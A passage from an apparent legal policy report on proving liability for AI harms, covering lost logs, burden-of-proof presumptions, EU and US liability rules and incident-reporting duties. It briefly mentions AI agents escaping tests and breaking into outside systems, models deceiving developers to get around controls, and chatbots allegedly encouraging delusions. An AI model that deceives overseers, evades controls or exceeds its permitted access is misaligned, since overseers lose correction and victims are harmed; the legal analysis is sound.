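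It is less clear whether a safety flag should trigger the duty to preserve evidence. A developer whose system flags a conversation as a suicide risk might reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, particularly after a dozen families have sued. But few flagged conversations end in a death, and courts generally require more than a possibility of litigation. If a flag did trigger the duty, a developer with a good detection system would have to preserve far more than one with no such system.

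### The Tesla crash data

On April 25, 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car compiled a "snapshot" of what its cameras and software had detected, sent it to Tesla and marked its own copy for deletion. This is standard practice, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. The engineer Philip Koopman notes in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that data from a crashed Tesla can also show whether Autopilot was on.

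The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023, but Tesla told them and the court that it had no snapshot. In August 2024 they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Within minutes, a hacker working for them found the snapshot in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it on the night of the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Nobody has fully explained why Tesla could not find the data. One Autopilot engineer testified that someone had probably acted to delete the server copy, and jurors heard from an engineer who could not say how the data had been deleted or moved (Bolado 2025, *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial*).

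The plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, or at least a ruling that Autopilot was defective. Because the data were no longer missing, they relied on the part of Rule 37 that covers disobeying discovery orders. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom refused. She found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything, and the plaintiffs had the snapshot well before trial. She called Tesla's failure negligent and made it pay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs.

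Such an order repays the plaintiffs but adds no penalty, so on its own it gives a company little reason to search harder next time. The jury, however, found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025 and ordered it to pay $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said the snapshot helped its case because it showed that the driver had time to react. But someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. Tesla called the dispute an "irrelevant issue" when it asked for a new trial. Bloom refused the request in February 2026, by which time Tesla had already said it would appeal.

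In October 2025 another Florida judge ruled that Tesla had wilfully disregarded two discovery orders from 2023 (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla did not hand over 123,000 pages of the disputed material until that July. It is easier to show that a company chose to withhold documents it produced two years late than to show that it chose to withhold a file its engineers say they could not find.

The Benavides family recovered the snapshot because the police had a second copy. Chatbot cases rarely have an equivalent copy, because the chatbot's safety flags and system instructions never reach the user's phone. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that even with cars, Tesla has since tightened access and he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

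### The conversations of Stein-Erik Soelberg

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had posted some of his conversations with ChatGPT on social media. Fortune (2025) reports that the public chats contain nothing specific about killing himself or his mother. Adams's estate says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history. Adams was not the user, so her estate could not simply open the account.

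The missing conversations could help either side, and the estates of mother and son may need different parts of them. The judge in the son's separate federal suit said that encouraging delusions that led to Adams's death is not necessarily the same issue as encouraging self-harm, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

In Raine, by contrast, OpenAI filed the transcripts itself. It had a legitimate reason to treat the Adams estate differently at first, since a company generally has no duty to give a plaintiff another person's conversations before discovery. Federal privacy law may also restrict what it can disclose, though how that law applies to chatbots is unsettled. Even so, a developer has a considerable advantage if it can supply the full record when that helps its case and otherwise wait for a court order.

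Delay adds to that advantage. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated the state suits, paused them, and barred discovery motions until a judge was in place to run the group. The bank acting as Adams's executor had opposed coordination. By August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether the estate will get the logs.

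A court can move faster when someone is in immediate danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled the delusions of a man who was stalking her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

### Twenty million chats

OpenAI probably still has Soelberg's conversations from that summer, including any he deleted, because of an unrelated copyright case. The New York Times and other newspapers, which allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, accused OpenAI of deleting much of its output data since the Times sued on December 27, 2023. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep logs it would otherwise delete (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, U.S. District Court for the Southern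 District of New York, 2025). She ended the requirement for new chats in October, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, according to Willison (2025).

The newspapers first wanted 1.4 billion logs, then asked for 120 million, and settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang refused, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that he recognised users' "sincere" privacy interests but found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were adequate safeguards. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones were tapped, because the users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million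 more logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The newspapers need to know how often something happens, and a sample of 20 million conversations would include about 20 instances of an event that occurs once in a million. But an injured person needs one particular conversation. If OpenAI held 20 billion logs, a random sample of 20 million would have only a 0.1% chance of including it, and the company would have removed the person's name. The original sample also leaves out temporary and deleted chats, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025). If people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their chats, the sample would understate how often people used it that way.

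The parties still dispute what is missing. In January 2026, the newspapers accused OpenAI of failing to maintain its output logs properly (Lidgett, 2026, *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*). In March, Magistrate Judge Wang found that OpenAI's designated witness had not prepared properly for his deposition (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*), but she put off deciding on sanctions. In July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed another motion, alleging that OpenAI had misrepresented its ability to search its training data. The claims about the logs and the training data remain allegations.

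### The case for deleting

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and legal troubles. Keeping every conversation so that a few injured users can sue puts at risk the privacy of millions of people who have no dispute. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), OpenAI told the court that nobody would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, and that chats deserve the same protection.

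Data protection law often requires deletion. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm may keep personal data only as long as its purpose for holding the data requires, and people can often demand erasure. The right to erasure has an exception for data needed for a legal claim, but that is a weak basis for storing all users' chats in case one user sues.

Hackers can also steal stored chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users sued OpenAI in September 2026, claiming that outside contractors review millions of conversations. Spouses, employers and prosecutors may seek chats too. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes how a New York judge blocked a subpoena for one user's ChatGPT records in June because they were legal research for a lawsuit. That reasoning would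 not have protected a user who had asked about depression. If people expect others to read their chats, some who need help will stop asking for it.

Cost is a weaker reason to delete text conversations than agent sessions. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing a billion conversations of 10 kilobytes each would cost about $200 a month. Storing a billion agent sessions with 50 megabytes of screenshots each would cost about $1 million a month. Securing and searching the records would cost more in both cases.

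These are good reasons to delete conversations, but privacy rarely justifies destroying old model versions, system instructions and test results, which usually contain little about users. A developer that erases chats from its legal archive but keeps their contents to train models is not mainly protecting privacy. The law lecturer Ryan Kriger told Bloomberg Law that companies that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. If they collected less, however, injured users would have even less evidence.

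### Keeping evidence without exposing everyone

A developer could delete most chats quickly but keep flagged ones for longer, much as Anthropic does, and let users or their families stop deletion with a simple request. This would reduce privacy only a little, but it would lose evidence of slow harms that nobody flags.

An outside custodian could cover more cases. The developer would encrypt each log and split the key with the custodian, so that neither could read the log alone. They would combine their parts only with the user's consent or a court order, and destroy the log once the deadline for suing had passed. A hacker would have to break into both organisations to read a log. Someone would still have to pay the custodian, and every litigant who wanted a log would ask a court to open it.

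Tamper-evident logs solve a different problem, which is that the defendant could edit the record. A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a text, and changing even one letter gives a different code. Each entry's code can also depend on the code before it:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If the developer sends the latest code to an outside body every day, the developer cannot secretly rewrite last month's entries, because the recalculated codes would no longer match. The outside body never sees the conversations. The developer could delete the text and keep only the codes, and a user with an exact copy could still prove it was genuine. But the codes cannot recover a conversation that nobody saved, or show what a system never recorded.

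### Duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically, including events that help to identify risks. Article 19 makes providers keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

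Keeping logs for six months would be much better than keeping none, but if a rejected applicant learns of a fault in the seventh month, the deployer could already have lawfully deleted the evidence. Most companion chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, so the duty to keep logs would not help their users. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

Yao would use tort law instead. The firm that controls an agent's logging would have to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. Missing or selective logs would count as evidence of a design defect, and could justify an adverse inference or a shift in the burden of proof. This would cover developers that never recorded anything, whom Rule 37(e) leaves out because they have not lost any data.

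The proposal is untested in court and sets no retention period, so a developer could not be sure whether deleting chats after 30 days made its product defective. Product liability also requires the defect to cause the injury. Poor logging did not make Heyneman's agent agree to the sponsorship, although it could prevent him from proving who was at fault. Calling the missing log a defect therefore helps him only if the court also changes what he has to prove about the cause.

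## Shifting the burden of proof to the developer

Suppose an AI assistant runs the heating in Elena's flat and can also close the air vents. One night her gas heater runs with the vents shut, and she suffers carbon monoxide poisoning. She blames the assistant. Its developer replies that she may have closed the vents herself, or that the heater may have been faulty. A log of the assistant's commands would probably settle the dispute, but only the developer could have kept one. A court could make Elena's case easier in four ways.

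| Device | What Elena must show first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to hand over evidence | Her claim is plausible | The developer must produce its log and test results, but Elena still has to prove everything |
| Presumption of defect or fault | A specified fact, such as the developer's refusal to produce the log | The court treats the assistant as defective, or the developer as careless, unless the developer disproves it |
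| Presumption of causation | For example, that the assistant was defective and that such a defect typically causes this kind of injury | The court accepts that the defect poisoned her unless the developer disproves it |
| Full reversal | Her injury, and that the assistant was running at the time | The developer must prove that the assistant was safe or did not cause the injury |

Presumptions also vary in strength. In American federal courts, a defendant can usually defeat one by producing some contrary evidence, and the claimant must still persuade the jury. Under a stronger presumption, the defendant must persuade the court that the presumed fact is false, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

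### Accidents that call for an explanation

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man walking past, who had no way of knowing what the people upstairs had done wrong. The court held that the fall was itself evidence of carelessness and left the flour dealer to explain it. This rule, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), applies to accidents that rarely happen without carelessness, when the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident and the victim did not contribute to it. In most American states, it allows but does not require a jury to infer negligence. The majority in the 1944 Coca-Cola bottle case relied on this rule, while Justice Traynor argued alone for strict liability.

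Elena would have trouble using it, because she and the heater's maker also had some control over what happened. Users share control of most AI systems through their instructions and settings. Courts also have little experience judging which AI failures usually involve carelessness.

*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) extended the rule to several defendants. Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with a pain in his shoulder, and the muscles around it later wasted away. He had been unconscious, so he could not say who had hurt him or how. The California Supreme Court held that the doctors and nurses in charge of him could each be called on to explain the injury. At the retrial, those who testified said they had seen nothing that could have caused it. The judge found them liable anyway, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 1949. The rule gives colleagues a strong reason to say what they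 know, but some of these defendants had very likely done nothing wrong.

The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein generalize this reasoning in *Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001). They call the loss of a person's ability to prove her case *evidential damage* and argue that whoever wrongfully causes it should bear the uncertainty. On this view, each of the careless hunters in *Summers v. Tice* was responsible for the missing proof, even if his own shot missed. A court could make the party that caused the gap disprove the claim or pay for the lost evidence. If the log would have given Elena a one in three chance of winning €300,000, its absence cost her €100,000.

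The doctrine covers only evidence that someone wrongfully lost or withheld, so a developer that never kept a log has caused evidential damage only if it should have kept one.

### The European Union's new directive

Several of these devices appear in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. The directive covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 8, 2026, a cutoff that a correction in May made one day earlier. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial update counts as a new release.

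Liability under the directive is strict. The 1985 rules left room to argue that software was not a product, but the new definition includes it, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies non-commercially.

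The directive's treatment of bad advice is less clear. Under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, information is not a product. The European Union's Court of Justice had already held in *Krone* (2021) that a newspaper was not a defective product for printing a health column that advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot developer could argue that a dangerous answer is also just information. Claimants could reply that, under the same recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

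Under Article 9, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, but it can require the defendant to compile scattered data into a new document that the claimant can understand. The defendant can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as the app history on Elena's phone.

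This is a considerable change in countries where litigants could demand few documents from each other. *EU Product Liability Directive*, a client briefing from the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond the country's existing procedure. It also warns companies that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. A company that routed its safety research through its own legal department, as Meta's former researchers describe, would have less protection in those states than in the United States.

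Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, who has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But it lists five situations in which the court must presume part of this.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
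| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these the claimant could not fully prove |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, though the directive does not specify how strong the contrary evidence must be.

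The last presumption is the one most clearly written with AI in mind. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. Having to show only that a defect is "likely" makes the claimant's task much easier in countries where judges normally want something close to certainty. It may change very little in countries such as Ireland, where "more likely than not" is already enough.

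The directive also helps people who do not know whom to sue. If Elena cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, she can ask the shop that sold her the assistant to name one. The shop becomes liable unless it does so, or names its own supplier, within a month. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A developer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the developer knew. Under negligence, a firm can sometimes benefit from skipping a study, but under this test it gains nothing if existing methods could have revealed the defect.

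The relevant period includes the time when the product stays under the manufacturer's control, for example because the manufacturer can still update it. A chatbot developer would therefore find it hard to rely on what scientists knew on launch day. The defence is more promising for slow psychological harms, because a developer could argue that nobody could have recognised such an effect without several years of data, even if only the developer could have collected it. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

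### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states have to pass by December 9. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, including Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, which were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

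In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite the law. Even countries that meet the deadline may differ in how they treat claimants. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the "excessive difficulties" test easier to meet, and the EU's courts may have to decide whether that is allowed.

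### Elena's claim under the old and new rules

If Elena's assistant went on sale in 2025, the 1985 rules apply. She has to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused her poisoning. The developer may argue that its software is not a product. National procedure determines whether she can see the log. Without the log, her expert can say only that the assistant is one of three possible causes.

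A judge could still infer a defect from strong circumstantial evidence, but Elena would probably lose. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a vaccine case, the Court of Justice ruled that the old directive did not allow national courts to presume causation automatically from a fixed set of facts.

Now suppose the assistant goes on sale in January 2027, in a country that has adopted the new rules. Elena produces her medical records, a photograph of the closed vents and complaints from two other users. This evidence makes her claim plausible, so the court orders the developer to hand over the log. If the log shows that the assistant shut the vents while the heater was on, that is an obvious malfunction, and carbon monoxide poisoning is a typical result. If it shows that Elena shut them from her phone, she will probably lose, which is the right outcome.

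The developer may instead have the log but refuse to produce it. The court then presumes that the assistant was defective, but not that the defect poisoned Elena. For the court to presume that too, she would have to identify a particular defect, such as closing the vents without checking the heater, and argue that her injury is typical of it. The refusal does not show which defect the assistant had, so a court might hesitate to presume causation. She could also argue that the refusal left her with excessive difficulties in proving causation and that the assistant was the likely cause.

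### If the log never existed

Suppose instead that the developer never recorded the assistant's commands. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A court can order a company to compile a report from data it holds, but not from data that nobody collected. The developer has disclosed everything it has, so the presumption for failing to disclose does not apply.

The presumption for breaking a safety rule would help if the law required the assistant to keep a log. The recitals specifically apply it to products that lack the means to record their operation as the law requires. But the AI Act's postponed logging duties will not have started when Elena's assistant goes on sale, and they may never cover it. The recitals also concern whether a product *can* record its operation, so a company whose staff deleted the logs could argue that the product itself complied.

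Elena cannot easily rely on an obvious malfunction either, because she would have to show that it caused her injury, and the missing log was her best evidence of that. That leaves the presumption for excessive difficulties. The directive mentions technical and scientific complexity "in particular", so the difficulties could also come from another source, such as missing records. But Elena must still show that the assistant was the likely cause, and she has not done so while three explanations are equally plausible. The two other complaints might be enough, especially if her expert can make the same version of the assistant repeat the mistake.

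The directive therefore works much better against a developer that hides its records than against one that never made any. If no law requires records, a developer that expects its records to look bad is better off not keeping them.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The new rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to property or data, except property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. Only individuals can claim for these losses. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not make a company pay for money lost in this way.

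The directive also does not cover someone who uses a sound product carelessly. Suppose a clinic uses an AI triage system on children, although the system's instructions limit it to adults. The system ranks a sick girl as non-urgent, and she gets worse while she waits. Her parents would have to sue the clinic for fault under national law.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims like this in September 2022. Under Article 3, a court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, even before the parents sued, if they had asked for it and been refused. A court could also have ordered a defendant to preserve evidence. If the clinic disobeyed either order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care in the way the evidence was meant to prove.

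Article 4 dealt with causation, which in an AI case has two links. The clinic's mistake has to have affected the system's output, and the output has to have harmed the girl. The court would have presumed the link between the mistake and the output if the parents showed three things:

- The clinic broke a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach influenced the ranking.
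- The ranking led to the girl's injury.

The parents would not have had to explain why the system ranked her as it did, but they would still have needed medical evidence that the delay hurt her. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the clinic showed that the parents could reasonably get enough evidence to prove the link. For other systems, it would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

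The proposal would have done little about records that never existed. Article 3 covered only evidence at a company's disposal. Article 4 listed the breaches that could support the causal presumption against the provider of a high-risk system, such as poor training data or inadequate human oversight, but the list did not include failure to keep logs. The power to order preservation would have helped only people who acted before their evidence disappeared.

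Lawmakers paused work on the proposal until they had finished the AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a Paris summit where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have influenced the decision but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

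Opinions differ on whether this left a serious gap. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability* argued that ordinary national liability law and the new product rules should suffice. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, Axel Voss, the centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, thought the product rules left enough "loopholes" to justify it.

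The agent break-ins of 2026 have strengthened Voss's case. The product rules generally apply only after a company has placed a product on the EU market or put it into service there. An agent that escapes from a test in another country and damages a European company's server would probably fall outside them, both because it was still in testing and because the victim is a business. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that several members of Parliament see such incidents as evidence of gaps in the law (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026).

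Parliament debated the issue in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But regulators enforce the AI Act mainly through corrective orders and fines, and fines do not compensate the people harmed. The Commission has not made a new proposal.

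### Proposals in the United States

American claimants already have broad discovery, so bills in Congress concentrate on what they must prove. The most detailed is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced in September 2025. The bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or a defective product. Claimants would normally have to prove every element by the usual "more likely than not" standard.

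The bill makes two exceptions to this. Under one, a court or jury *may* infer a defect without proof of what exactly went wrong, if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely due to other causes. This is close to *res ipsa loquitur*, and it would give Elena the same trouble, because she cannot rule out the heater or herself as the cause.

An AI system that breaks an applicable safety law would count as defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. The claimant would still have to prove causation. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about defending drug and device makers, criticises this rule as more aggressive than the EU directive, which only presumes a defect and lets the manufacturer rebut that presumption.

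The bill has no penalty of its own for missing records. People would have four years to sue from the time they discover, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, but the bill would not require developers to keep logs that long. It would do more to prevent developers from avoiding liability. They could not unreasonably limit their liability through their terms of use, and a deployer could have to pay in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

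The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* includes an endorsement from the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members would gain from more lawsuits. Two more senators signed on in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, but PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as in committee in June. The bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. Durbin is retiring, so someone else would have to lead a new attempt in the Senate.

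Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have also introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Before introducing the bill, Hawley said it would cover reckless design and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so a claimant would depend even more on the developer's internal records. At a hearing that week, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

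Some senators have considered making developers prove to the government that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a possible power for the commerce secretary to request this proof. The secretary could use the power before anyone was injured, which would make it useful for slow or scattered harms that rarely lead to lawsuits. It would not by itself help an injured person win compensation.

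Congress has passed none of these proposals. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills for January on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### When a presumption makes records worth keeping

Suppose 100 people a year blame the heating assistant for accidents that cost them €1 million each, but it caused only 40 of the accidents. Keeping a log would cost the developer €1 million a year and let courts identify those 40 correctly, so the developer would pay €41 million a year in total. Without a log, the developer's cost would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

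| Rule when there is no log | Claims that succeed | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove everything | 5 | €5 million |
| The court presumes causation if the claimant shows that it was likely | 30 | €30 million |
| The court presumes causation in every case | 100 | €100 million |

Only the last rule makes the log worth keeping. If exactly 40 claims succeeded, the developer would pay for the right number of accidents but would still save €1 million by not keeping a log. A presumption therefore encourages record-keeping only if it exposes developers to the risk of paying for accidents they did not cause.

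A developer with a good log can rebut the presumption in the other 60 cases, so innocent firms can avoid paying as long as the record can show what happened. Rebuttal doesn't help a company that has good reasons to keep no log, such as one whose app runs entirely on the user's phone to protect privacy. It also fails when the log is complete but nobody knows whether the product can cause the harm. If a court presumed that a companion chatbot had caused a user's depression, the developer could produce every conversation and still be unable to disprove it. The maker of Bendectin faced a similar problem with a drug that was probably safe.

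A small firm may also be unable to afford the experts it needs to rebut a presumption. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the Article 10 presumptions. At a meeting in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that inconsistent national laws could increase litigation.

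Shifting the burden of proof makes the trade secret problem worse, since a developer may have to disclose its test results or model settings to defend itself. The directive lets courts redact documents and restrict who can read them or attend hearings. Like American protective orders, these limits also keep the evidence from other victims.

A presumption may encourage paperwork instead of safety if developers can rebut it by showing that they followed a procedure. This danger was greater under the AI Liability Directive, which centered on the developer's fault. Under the product liability directive, an assistant can be defective even if the developer completed many risk assessments, so the developer needs evidence about what the product did. Even so, because breaking a safety rule triggers a presumption, companies have a reason to document their compliance with each rule, whether or not it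 prevents much harm.

A rebuttable presumption does not prevent settlements that reveal no evidence. As in the drug cases, a developer whose log would help other victims would rather pay Elena generously than produce it. It could even refuse a court order to produce the log and accept the presumption, which applies only to her case. Member states can penalize this refusal, but the directive does not require them to.

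The directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the Commission to collect them in a public database. The Commission must also report by December 2030 on how the rules are working. Cases settled before judgment will not appear in the database, so if the presumptions mostly lead developers to settle quickly, the Commission will see few cases and could wrongly conclude that few people were hurt.

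## Duties to report incidents, and protection for those who do

A presumption helps someone like Elena only after she has noticed her injury, suspected the AI system and found a lawyer. A reporting duty can work earlier, because the company has to report an incident even if no victim has noticed it. By the end of 2026, AI developers faced five such duties or demands, though two were not yet fully in effect.

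| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, an authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's annual reports |
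| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A serious incident linked to the system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | National regulators | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office | No duty to publish |
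| White House demand, October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | Not fully specified | Full disclosure, at least from Anthropic |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, loss of control of a model and tampering with or theft of its weights, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

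Under these definitions, California would probably not receive a report about any of the chatbot deaths now before its courts. A suicide after months of conversation is a single death, and the model was doing roughly what it normally does.

Federal law adds little. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked, no consumer was hurt and the discovery is not material to investors.

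The White House demand is much broader on paper, and it also calls for companies to repair the damage. It came on October 9 from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI. The task force said the process is "not optional" but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It also did not define an incident, so each company still has to decide what to report.

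### When a report depends on a known cause

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of such a link, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. But the Act counts an incident as serious only if the system directly or indirectly led to the harm, so a company that knows only that a user was hurt can argue that the 15 days have not started. That argument is weakened by the Act's requirement that companies monitor their high-risk products after sale, but the specific duty to investigate an incident begins only after the company has reported it.

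Suppose two companies each hear of 100 serious injuries among their users, and each company's system contributed to 20 of them. The first company investigates, links 15 injuries to its system and files 15 reports. The second doesn't investigate and files no reports. A regulator who compared the number of reports would conclude that the second company's product was safer.

Some regulators require reports before anyone knows the cause. American drug makers must report serious, unexpected adverse events to the FDA within 15 days, "whether or not considered drug related". Under the FDA's rules, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, makes carmakers report certain crashes if driver-assistance software was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, whoever was at fault.

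Reporting rules depend on what a company can find out. In the first crash figures NHTSA released, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver-assistance software. Tesla had many cars with this software on the road, and they also sent crash data back automatically, while some competitors mostly had to wait for complaints. NHTSA warned readers not to use the figures to compare manufacturers.

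A similar rule for AI agents could require a report whenever an agent entered an outside system without permission, even if it did no damage. The events of 2026 give some idea of what that rule would have covered.

### The break-ins of 2026

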